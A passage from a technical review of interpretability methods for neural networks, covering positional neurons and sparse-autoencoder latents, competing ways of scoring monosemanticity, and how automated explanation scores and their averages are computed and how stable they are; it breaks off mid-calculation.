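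A version of the small model trained without any positional encoding still developed many strong positional neurons, but none were oscillatory. Most of the positional information it learned was coarser, such as whether a token comes before or after a certain point.

Gurnee and colleagues report similar results in GPT-2, with a variety of positional patterns concentrated in layers 0–2. They found this surprising because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to its input, and that vector could in principle supply the same information directly.

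Gurnee's position neurons come from a search for universal neurons, which must have close counterparts in other models. This probably excludes many weaker position neurons. Suppose two neurons in different models vary with position in the same way and are otherwise uncorrelated. If position explains 10% of each neuron's variance, the correlation between them is 0.10. To exceed Gurnee's threshold of 0.5, position would have to explain more than half of the variance. The weak patterns that Voita found in later layers of OPT might therefore also exist in GPT-2 without appearing in Gurnee's results.

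Bau and colleagues also found position neurons by comparing models. One of their rankings of the neurons in their English–Spanish model favours neurons with a good match in every other model. Position explains more than 60% of the variance for eight of the top ten neurons in that ranking. This shows that position is one of the things different models most reliably represent in single neurons, at least in these translation networks, though it doesn't mean that most neurons in the model are positional.

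### Position latents in sparse autoencoders

In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied an autoencoder trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer. This input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Combining each of about 50,000 tokens with each of the 128 positions used in training therefore generates every possible input, about 6.4 million in total.

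Chughtai and Lau averaged each latent's activation over all tokens at each position, and took the highest of the 128 averages as its position score. This works well here because most latents respond to few tokens. A latent with a value of 20 on one token and 0 on all others averages 0.0004 at every position, so it scores only 0.0004. The score would be less useful elsewhere, since a latent with a constant value of 3 would score 3 even though position doesn't affect it. They also checked that the activations of their positional latents varied little from token to token.

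Chughtai and Lau found about 50 positional latents out of 24,576, or 0.2%. The first few positions each have at least one latent of their own, while later positions share latents that cover a range. Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors, especially later in the context, so a separate latent for each would improve the reconstruction very little. Positional latents and token latents were almost entirely separate, but Chughtai and Lau don't expect this to hold in later layers, where attention mixes positional and token information.

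Positional latents also help explain why some GPT-2 autoencoders work badly on long texts. Beyond position 128, latents for much earlier positions reactivated, and some token latents fired on the wrong tokens. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" also fired on "leep" late in a text. This plausibly explains why an outside researcher found poor reconstruction when testing Bloom's autoencoders on longer contexts. Running a position test beyond the training length could therefore make ordinary token latents look positional. Chughtai and Lau note that autoencoders for Pythia, which uses rotary embeddings instead of a vector for each position, don't seem to have this problem.

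Gao and colleagues also described position latents in GPT-2, some of which activate more strongly early in the context and others late. Rank correlation suits these latents better than mutual information does, because much of the change is in how strongly they activate. An early latent and a late one could be an opposite pair that represents a single direction.

In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found sentence-tracking and paragraph-tracking latents mainly before layer 10 and context-tracking latents throughout the model. They suggest that the model keeps this information available because it is relevant to nearly every prediction. For example, a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer.

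### Which findings can be compared

Voita's comparison of OPT models is the only evidence here about model size. Adding GPT-2 or Gemma to the trend would mix differences in size with differences in positional encoding, context length and the test used.

Voita's and Gurnee's results are broadly comparable because both use mutual information with absolute position and both find positional neurons in early layers. Comparing their counts would require using the same cut-off, context length and rule for what is active, and dropping Gurnee's requirement that neurons be universal.

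Sun's layer-by-layer results are harder to compare with either neuron study. The sentence and paragraph classes have no equivalent in those studies, which measure position only from the start of the context. Even for context-tracking latents, the tests detect different patterns. Sun's would miss a neuron that oscillates three or more times, and Voita's would miss a latent that is always active but grows stronger. So the absence of oscillating patterns from Sun's results isn't evidence that Gemma lacks them.

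The figure of about 50 latents in GPT-2 comes from one dictionary at the model's input, and most of these latents might not qualify under the other tests. A latent active at just one of 128 positions has a frequency of 0.8%, far too low to be included in Sun's study of dense latents, and a mutual information of 0.046, just below Voita's cut-off. A latent active at two positions would have a mutual information of 0.080, which is above Voita's cut-off.

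## Monosemantic: one concept, measured how?

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to only one concept. Researchers can test for the other categories by counting things such as activations, tokens and positions, but to test for monosemanticity they need a separate source of concepts. They have used lists of artificial features, human labels, a second network that rates how alike two images are, and the other latents in the same dictionary.

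The informal definition doesn't specify what counts as a single concept or whether weak activations matter. Golden retrievers and Labradors could count as two concepts, because they are separate breeds, or as one, because they are the same kind of dog. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, ask whether autoencoder features separate the different meanings of one word. By that standard, a latent that fires on every "bank" has merged two concepts, although it is a perfect token detector. Weak activations can also change the result. The Arabic-script latent described earlier almost always responds to Arabic script when it is strongly active but usually to other text when it is barely active, so whether it counts as monosemantic depends on which activations the test includes.

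*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria researchers use for calling a unit monosemantic: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a particular concept, a short description fits it, it plays a single causal role, or nobody can split it into smaller parts. The same unit can pass one and fail another. The paper argues that a unit is monosemantic if and only if it corresponds to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Existing numerical scores mostly measure the first two criteria, so on this argument they provide evidence of monosemanticity but don't define it.

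### Known features in a toy model

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, knew exactly what the concepts were because they made them. They trained small networks on compressed mixtures of 512 artificial features. To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded the neuron's responses, $a_1$ to $a_{512}$. The score is the strongest response divided by the sum of all responses:

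$$r=\frac{a_{\text{strongest}}}{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_{512}+10^{-10}}$$

Negative responses count as zero in the sum, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero when a neuron never responds. A neuron that responds to one feature scores 1, and a neuron that responds equally to $n$ features scores $1/n$.

Jermyn and colleagues generally call a neuron monosemantic if $r$ is above 0.999. A neuron with responses of 1 and 0.1 scores 1/1.1, or 0.91, and fails. If the strongest response is 1, the other 511 must add up to no more than about 0.001. They call the exact threshold arbitrary, but a slightly different one would give similar counts because many neurons in their models score almost exactly 1. In one model, 503 features each had one neuron that passed, five had two, and the remaining four had only "mostly-monosemantic" neurons, with scores between 0.9 and 0.999. With a threshold of 0.9, all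 512 features would have had a monosemantic neuron.

The formula adds up responses, so many weak ones can count as much as one strong one. A neuron with one response of 1 and a hundred responses of 0.01 scores 0.5, the same as a neuron that responds equally to two unrelated features.

Testing one feature at a time can also make a neuron look more monosemantic than it is. If three unwanted features each add 0.1 to the input of a neuron with a bias of −0.2, each feature alone leaves the neuron at zero, so none of them lowers its score. When all three are present, the total is 0.1 and the neuron fires. This could happen because the training samples contained an average of eight features and the monosemantic neurons had negative biases.

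### Scores based on labelled concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, but researchers can label examples of a few concepts. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start with texts that do or don't contain a concept, such as toxicity. They then train decision trees, which classify a text by comparing latent values with thresholds, and record three things:

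- $\text{acc}_0$, the accuracy of the best single latent
- $\text{acc}_1$, the accuracy of the best remaining latent after they remove the first
- $\text{cum}_i$, the accuracy as they allow the tree to use more latents

The Feature Monosemanticity Score combines them:

$$\text{FMS}=\text{acc}_0\times\frac{\text{local}+\text{global}}{2}$$

$$\text{local}=2(\text{acc}_0-\text{acc}_1),\qquad \text{global}=1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{cum}_i-\text{acc}_0)$$

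The local part is high if removing the best latent also removes the concept. The global part is high if adding more latents does not improve accuracy. In one example, the best latent in an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B has 75% accuracy. Removing it lowers accuracy by only 5 percentage points, so the local part is 0.10. The global part is 0.79, and the published score is 0.34.

These quantities mainly measure whether each concept has only one latent. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls this non-redundancy and distinguishes it from monosemanticity, which means that each latent has only one concept. Suppose two latents both detect toxicity perfectly and respond to nothing else. Both are monosemantic, but removing one leaves the accuracy at 100%, so the local part is 0 and the score is 0.5. Conversely, a latent that fires on both toxic text and recipes can score 1 if the non-toxic examples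 include no recipes.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. If no latent carries any information about the concept, every accuracy is 50%. The local part is then 0, but the global part is 1 because extra latents don't improve on the first, and the score is 0.25. The project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* gives an average of 0.27 for ordinary autoencoders and 0.52 for "guided" ones, which reserve a latent for each labelled concept during training. An accuracy of 75% shows that ordinary latents can be informative despite their low average score, so a reader needs the accuracies behind the score to tell a weak detector from a redundant one. The code on the same page increases the depth of the tree one level at a time, and a three-level tree can use up to seven latents, so $n$ isn't the number of latents.

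Concepts may also be spread over several units. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), combinations of units consistently matched meanings better than the best single unit did. In the same paper, more stable units tended to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares the distributions of a unit's activations on different labelled classes, such as the topics in a collection of news articles, and scores how distinct they are with the Jensen–Shannon distance. The paper treats greater separation as greater monosemanticity, but a latent that responds to several topics can score higher than one that responds to a single topic. For example, if four topics are equally common, one latent might fire only on sport, while a second has a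 value of 1 on world news, 2 on sport, 3 on business and 4 on science. The second latent's four distributions don't overlap, so its Jensen–Shannon divergence is the highest possible. The sport latent reaches only 41% of that maximum because its distributions for the other three topics are identical.

*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) uses another measure abbreviated "MS". It takes a neuron's average squared distance from its overall mean on inputs that contain a feature, and divides this by the neuron's variance over all inputs. For a neuron that is either on or off and fires on all inputs containing the feature, the score is $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is its activation frequency. Such a neuron scores 999 if it is active on 0.1% of inputs and 9 if it is active on 10%, whether or not it also fires on a second concept.

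### Similarity between the images that activate a latent

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, do without labels. They trained autoencoders mostly on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and scored each latent by how alike the images are that activate it. An outside image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images $n$ and $m$. The researchers rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and write the result as $\tilde a_n$. The score is an average over all pairs of images, in which a pair counts for more when both images activate the latent strongly:

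$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a formula that divides by the number of pairs instead of their total weight. Under that formula, a latent active on 1% of images couldn't score above about 0.0001. Both versions of the paper report scores up to 1, so the scores must come from the formula above.

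Pach and colleagues call the score reliable and well aligned with human perception of similarity, because human judges agreed with it in 82.8% of comparisons. They set no cut-off. CLIP's own neurons score about 0.01, and the best latent in each autoencoder scores between 0.57 and 1.00.

Part of this gap comes from the rescaling. A CLIP neuron's values can be positive or negative, so an ordinary image might have a value of about 0.5 after rescaling. Suppose the neuron reaches 1 on pictures of dogs, which make up 1% of the images. Pairs of dog pictures then supply only about 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is almost the same as the average similarity across all the images. This would explain why CLIP's neurons all have nearly the same score, with an average of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less in every layer tested. Such a score doesn't establish that the images that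 activate a neuron most are unrelated, although they are in the example that Pach and colleagues show.

The highest scores have a similar problem, because a latent active on only two test images gets a score equal to the similarity of those two. The widest autoencoders, with 64 times as many latents as CLIP has dimensions, have a best score of 1.00 in every layer and worst scores between −0.10 and −0.14. Latents that fire on a handful of images would be expected to produce both extremes.

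The choice of encoder affects the score even more. Switching the encoder from DINOv2 to CLIP raises the score of CLIP's neurons from 0.01 to 0.48, because CLIP gives almost any two images fairly similar vectors. One remedy is to treat the neurons' score under each encoder as a baseline and measure what fraction of the distance from that baseline to 1 a score covers. For one autoencoder on CLIP's last layer, the average score is 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. After the correction, these averages become 0.22 and 0.27.

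### Similarity between sets of active latents

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, remove the outside encoder and describe each image by the latents that it activates. They name their score after Amos Tversky, a psychologist who modelled the similarity of two objects in terms of the features they share and the features that only one of them has. For images with sets of active latents $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

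$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cap B|+\alpha|A\setminus B|+\beta|B\setminus A|}$$

With the paper's values of $\alpha=\beta=1$, the similarity of two images is the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either. A latent counts as active when its value exceeds its average on the training data. A latent's score is the average similarity of up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

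They reason that a latent for bird wings should often be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a latent with several unrelated meanings should be active alongside a more varied set. Suppose two images both activate the latents for wings, beaks and feathers, and each also activates one latent that the other doesn't. The images share three of the five latents, so their similarity is 0.6.

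The autoencoder has in effect replaced the outside encoder, so a latent's score depends on the rest of its dictionary. If a larger dictionary splits the beak latent into separate latents for different species, the wings latent's score falls even if it fires on exactly the same images. The number of active latents also affects the score. Any two images that activate the tested latent share at least that latent, so if each image has 10 active latents, the lowest possible similarity is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64, it is 1/127, or 0.008. This may partly explain why Filus and Pokuciński found much higher scores for TopK autoencoders with $k=10$ than for those with larger $k$.

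### Four hard cases

An invented collection of images shows how the scores treat difficult latents. It contains 100 equally common kinds of thing. Four latents are either silent or have a value of 1, except where stated:

- The red latent fires on red objects, spread evenly over 20 kinds.
- The breeds latent fires on golden retrievers and Labradors.
- The koala latent fires on koalas, and has a value of 0.05 on 20 other kinds.
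- The mixed latent fires on cats and cars, which makes it a standard example of polysemanticity.

For the image-similarity score, two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.7, a pair with one image of each breed has 0.6, and all other pairs have 0. For the Tversky score, every image activates ten latents. Two images of the same kind share five, a pair with one image of each breed shares four, and other pairs share only the latent under test. For the labelled score, no other latent carries information about the concept, and the examples without the concept are spread evenly over everything else.

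| Latent | Ratio of responses | Image similarity | Tversky | Labelled concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 if the list has "red"; 0.05 if it has 20 red things | 0.04 | 0.07 | 1.00 (label: red) |
| Breeds | 1 if the list has one entry for both; 0.5 if it has two | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.99 (label: golden retriever) |
| Koala | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.00 (label: koala) |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.99 (label: cat) |

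The red latent has a clear meaning, but its image-similarity score is a tenth of the mixed latent's. A red car and a red apple have little in common apart from colour, so most pairs of images that activate the red latent look unrelated. The mixed latent scores higher because half of its pairs show two cats or two cars. Similarity scores are therefore higher for narrow concepts, and a latent for one abstract concept can score lower than a latent that mixes two narrow ones. An encoder that gave more weight to colour would raise the red latent's score, but not the score of a latent for danger or for things in pairs.

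Pach and colleagues' results fit this. Their autoencoder, trained on photographs of plants and animals, had nested groups of latents, from 3 general ones to over 1,000 specialised ones. The average score was 0.06 in the most general group and 0.24 in the most specialised. A latent for a whole class of animals isn't obviously less monosemantic than a latent for one family, but its images vary more. A measure based on written descriptions can penalise abstract concepts less. For example, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses a language model to grade a list of concepts from 1 to 5 and allows the common theme to be abstract, while *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) compares several descriptions of the same feature.

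The breeds latent scores well on every measure except the ratio with separate entries, which shows how much the ratio depends on the list. Its labelled score is 0.99 because Labradors are rare among the images without golden retrievers. If they made up half of those images, the accuracy would drop to 75% and the score to 0.56. Whether the latent should pass depends on the level of detail a researcher wants, and Härle and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can be monosemantic under one definition of a concept and polysemantic under another. Dictionary size also matters because, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out, a dictionary with too few units must either miss some concepts or combine them.

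A latent can also seem more or less specific when judged by its effect on a model's output instead of by what activates it. Pach and colleagues found a latent that responded specifically to golden retrievers, but amplifying it could make a language model write about any kind of dog. They suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the autoencoder does.

The koala latent fails the ratio and both similarity scores because of its weak activations, but passes the labelled test, where a decision tree can set its threshold anywhere between 0.05 and 1. The weak activations supply half of the latent's total activity, so pairs of koalas make up only a quarter of the weight in the image-similarity score. Weak activations count even more heavily in the Tversky score, which counts every value above the latent's average equally. The average is 0.02, so 0.05 counts as much as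 1. If the weak activations were 0.01 instead, they would fall below the new average of 0.012, and the score would rise from 0.07 to 0.33.

### Two rankings of the same autoencoders

Filus and Pokuciński compared their score with the image-similarity score on 54 autoencoders. They trained 18 each on CLIP, BLIP2 and DINOv3, varying the activation rule, $k$ and dictionary size. To compute the image-similarity score for an autoencoder, they used the model it was trained on as the image encoder.

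CLIP's autoencoder ranked first in all 18 comparisons on the image-similarity score. On the Tversky score, CLIP's ranked first in 13 and BLIP2's in five, with smaller gaps between the models. The paper attributes the difference to CLIP's vectors, because two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. The image-similarity scores follow the same order. This is good evidence that the raw image-similarity score can't rank autoencoders that use different encoders. Using one encoder for all of them, or correcting for the baseline similarity, would test the score more fairly.

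The two measures also rank individual latents differently. Their correlation across an autoencoder's latents ranges from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the autoencoder. It is above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 DINOv3 autoencoders, and lowest for CLIP autoencoders trained with BatchTopK and $k=10$. In one DINOv3 example, a latent for islands and musical instruments has a Tversky score of 0.12, and a latent for animals, textures, boats and food has a score of 0.05. Their image-similarity scores are both about 0.3, but the second latent's is higher. The Tversky ranking seems right here, because a latent for two unrelated subjects is closer to monosemantic than a latent for four.

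The researchers tested which score better predicts the effect of deleting latents. They trained a classifier on each autoencoder's latents to recognise 100 kinds of image, deleted the latents it relied on most for one kind, and measured how much its accuracy on that kind fell. The table gives the correlation between this fall and an autoencoder's average score, across the 18 autoencoders for each model.

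| Model | Latents deleted | Tversky | Image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Filus and Pokuciński claim that their score is the better indicator when an encoder makes all images look alike, as CLIP does, and competitive otherwise. The table supports this claim but is weak evidence about monosemanticity, because deleting latents tests whether a concept depends on a few latents. A latent for both cats and cars would pass if deleting it stopped the classifier from recognising cats. A small $k$ may also raise both the score and the effect of each deletion, which would produce a correlation even if the score did not measure meaning. In their conclusion, they more modestly describe the score as a useful aid to estimation.

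Whether larger dictionaries appear more monosemantic also depends on the measure. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, autoencoders with more latents consistently had higher separability scores. For image-similarity scores, the effect of dictionary size depends on how researchers summarise the scores across latents. On CLIP's last layer, the average for one design rises from 0.16 to 0.23 as the dictionary grows from 1 to 4 times CLIP's width, then falls to 0.13 at 64 times. The best score in the dictionary rises from 0.82 to 1.00, partly because there are more latents to choose from. Pach and colleagues name wide dictionaries as one of the most important influences on monosemanticity, which holds for the best latent and for the number of latents above a given score, but not for the average latent.

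### Latents whose subject changes with the text

All of these measures assume that a latent keeps the same meaning wherever it fires. The forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a similar "monosemanticity assumption", that every variable a network represents has a single meaning in a good description of the network. The post adds that this assumption is hard to state precisely.

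Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma 2 2B that don't seem to represent one fixed concept. These latents, which they call context-binding latents, are mostly in the middle layers. They stay active over long stretches of text and appear to follow its current subject. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 point in opposite directions. In one text, the first fires on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, the first fires on healthcare and the second on a press conference. When given examples of latent 7541 from one text, a language model produced specific descriptions, such as references to a particular series of books. When the examples came from different texts, its descriptions were vague, such as lists of related items.

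They tested the idea by steering the model:

1. They gave Gemma a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases of five or more tokens on which each latent in a pair was active.
2. Gemma continued the text without steering. A second language model judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
3. They removed the pair's directions from Gemma's activations, added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text, and had Gemma write a new continuation.
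4. If the judgement changed, they recorded whether it had moved towards the latent they had steered with.

A pair counts as context-binding if more than 75% of the changes go the right way. One pair in layer 13 reached 81.5%, and one in layer 12 reached 76.5%. Random changes would go the right way about half the time, so steering with these latents seems to move the text towards the subject they had been following.

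The researchers then repeated the judgements with phrases from other texts. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the judge rated 2–5% of the continuations unclear when given phrases from the same text, and 53–80% when given phrases from other texts. A latent with a fixed subject, such as healthcare, should have stayed recognisable.

This is good evidence against a fixed subject, but it doesn't rule out a fixed abstract meaning. Suppose latent 7541 always represented "background facts" and latent 2009 "the latest development". Steering in the casino text would still produce facts about casinos, and a judge comparing them with phrases about healthcare could easily answer "unclear". Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such a meaning and that their findings don't directly prove the model has a binding mechanism. A stricter test would give the judge a written description of the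 proposed abstract meaning instead of phrases from other texts.

If the latents do bind to the current subject, whether they are monosemantic depends on the criterion. A similarity score would be high within one text and low across many. With a score based on labelled subjects, no label would fit. But a direction that always marks the current subject would have a stable function, much like the word "she", which refers to different people in different stories. It could meet the requirement in *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* for a single causally relevant variable, because the variable would stay the same while its value changed from text to text.

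## Explanation scores and the averages built from them

One criterion for calling a latent monosemantic is that a short description fits it. To test this, a person or a language model describes when the latent is active, and an explanation score measures how well the description fits or predicts its activity. (Similarity-based scores for monosemanticity need no description.) Papers usually report an average explanation score over many latents, which depends on how each latent was scored and which latents were included.

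### Human ratings and simulated activations

Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgement more than any automatic measure. One of them, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He wrote an interpretation of each unit and then gave points:

- 0–3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- 0–5 for how well the highlighted tokens fit it
- 0–3 for how well the next tokens that the unit promotes fit it
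- 1 extra point if some promoted tokens didn't fit but their effects were clearly separate in size from those of the tokens that did
- 0–3 for how specific the interpretation is

The maximum score is 14, because a unit with full marks for its promoted tokens can't earn the extra point. The team considered a latent quite interpretable if it scored above 8. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples, so the team sampled the whole range of activations. They divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn rated examples from each interval separately. Across 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

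Rating by hand is too slow for a whole dictionary. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the process for the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a neuron and writes a short explanation.
2. Using only the explanation, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of other passages. This step is called simulation.
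3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The test passages mix the neuron's strongest examples with random text. As Bricken and colleagues point out, a sparse unit is inactive on most random text, so this mainly tests whether the explanation distinguishes strong activations from zero. The explanation "Arabic script" would score well for the Arabic latent, even though most of the tokens that activate it weakly aren't Arabic.

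OpenAI's summary of the project reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. An outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), examined the best-explained 0.6% of neurons and found that their explanations had a precision of 0.64, meaning the neuron was inactive in 36 of every 100 cases where the explanation predicted activity.

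*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on vision neurons. Most evaluations check only whether an explanation matches the images that activate a neuron most, which measures recall but not precision. For the " bank" latent described earlier, the explanation "the word 'bank'" has a recall of 97% but a precision of 4.9%.

For their own automated score, Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict activations on a scale from 0 to 9 for 60 passages of nine tokens each. These included passages from every activation interval, random text, and 20 passages in which the latent's top tokens appeared in other contexts. These 20 can expose explanations that name the right token but omit the context in which it activates the latent. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

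They also tried weighting the passages by how common they are in real text. Almost all the weight then went to random passages, where the latent is nearly always inactive. An explanation could do well by almost always predicting zero, while a few false alarms lowered the score sharply. Suppose a latent is active in one passage in 1,000, and its explanation identifies 90% of the active passages but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its precision is 99% if half the test passages are active, but only 8% in ordinary text.

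### Detection and fuzzing

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced simulation with simpler tasks. They argue that because latents are sparse, an explanation should mainly predict whether a latent is active, not how strongly. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether those tokens activate it. With Llama 70B as the scorer, they estimate that scoring 100,000 latents costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

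Their comparisons used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent. To choose the activating ones, they ranked the latent's activating passages by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and took ten passages from each. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), following the implementation on the website Neuronpedia, uses 50 of each kind and also samples from ten groups.

Both this method and Bricken's include weak activations, but in very different proportions. Suppose a latent's highest activation is 11 and 90% of its activations are weak, meaning below 1. Sampling equally from equal-sized groups ranked by activation would make 90 of the 100 activating passages weak. Taking the same number from each of 11 equal intervals of strength, as in Bricken's method, would make only about 9% weak. A latent that is interpretable only when strongly active would therefore score much higher with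 Bricken's sampling.

The passages used to write an explanation also affect its score. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the strongest examples rarely matched non-activating text but missed many weaker activations. Explanations based on examples from the whole range of activation strengths covered more activations but were sometimes too broad. A test that used only the strongest examples would not show that the first kind misses weaker activations.

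Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores to the same explanation. Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents in one dictionary that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. One that fires only in mathematical text might be explained as "the word 'the'". If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, about 81% of 32-token passages contain it. In detection, the scorer would correctly classify every activating passage but only 19% of the others, for an accuracy of 60%. In fuzzing, if each non-activating passage has one randomly marked token, that token is "the" only 5% of the time, so accuracy would be 97.5%.

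Detection has the same weakness for rarer words. Suppose a latent activates on " bank" only in passages about rivers, and its explanation is "the word 'bank'". Random passages seldom contain the word, so the explanation scores nearly 100%. If every non-activating passage contained " bank" in its financial sense, accuracy would fall to 50%. In a forum discussion, an EleutherAI researcher suspected that random non-activating examples are why many token-in-context latents get explanations that mention only the token. EleutherAI was adding ways to choose non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones.

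Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind scored explanations with a method between detection and simulation. A language model reads the explanation and estimates, on a coarse scale, the latent's highest activation in each passage. The score is the rank correlation between the estimated and actual values.

| Score | What the explanation has to predict | Activating text in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating, Bricken and colleagues | a person judges the fit, including the effect on output | all strengths, in 11 equal intervals |
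| Simulation, Bills and colleagues | the activation on each token | the strongest examples; random text may add a few weaker ones |
| Simulation, Bricken and colleagues | the activation on each token, from 0 to 9 | all strengths, with extra examples from the top |
| Detection, Paulo and colleagues | whether a passage activates the latent | all strengths, in ten groups of equal size |
| Fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues | whether the marked tokens activate the latent | all strengths, in ten groups of equal size |
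| Rank correlation, Smith and colleagues | the highest activation in a passage | the strongest examples and examples from each quantile |

Except for the human rating, none of these scores measures how the latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. A low score can therefore mean that researchers described what activates the latent when its effect on the output would have explained it better.

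### Whether a latent keeps its score

Researchers often use scores to pick out individual latents, which works only if a latent gets a similar score when the test is repeated. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this on autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and measured the intraclass correlation (ICC):

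$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score across repeated tests. An ICC near 1 means a latent's score varies little across repeated tests compared with the differences between latents. The paper considers values below 0.5 poor. The table gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second.

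| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

When latents were rescored on new activating examples from the same text, their first simulation scores did not help predict their second. For both simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as random choices would. Score changes between different texts are harder to interpret, because a latent for computer code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. But results were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

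A low ICC can mean that the latents' underlying scores are similar, not only that the measurements are noisy. Suppose a latent's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 when the test is repeated. If the underlying scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 across latents, the ICC is 0.90. If that standard deviation is 0.02, the ICC is 0.14, because the latents are too alike to rank reliably even though each score is just as precise.

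Fuzzing does badly even when only the wording of an explanation changes. This is surprising because Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The rating scale may partly explain fuzzing's closer agreement, since its top mark was for explanations that describe "the activation of the tokens", which is close to what fuzzing tests. The comparison also covered only 81 explanations.

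Averages were much steadier than individual scores. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the differences between autoencoder designs were also small. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute at most 11% of the variance in any score to autoencoder design, less than the combined share of the four choices in the table. The largest difference on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and standard autoencoders on simulation. The same two designs differed by 0.01 on fuzzing.

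### Plain and frequency-weighted averages

A plain average counts every latent equally, however often it is active. Smith and colleagues recommend also reporting an average weighted by activation frequency:

$$\bar s_{\text{plain}}=\frac1M\sum_i s_i,\qquad \bar s_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of latent $i$, $p_i$ is its frequency and $M$ is the number of latents. The plain average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary. The weighted average is the expected score of an activation picked at random from the text, so it better describes what a researcher would see among the active latents in a passage.

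Suppose a dictionary has 990 latents with a frequency of 0.001 and a score of 0.9, and ten with a frequency of 0.3 and a score of 0.2. The plain average is

$$\frac{990\times0.9+10\times0.2}{1000}=0.89$$

and the weighted average is

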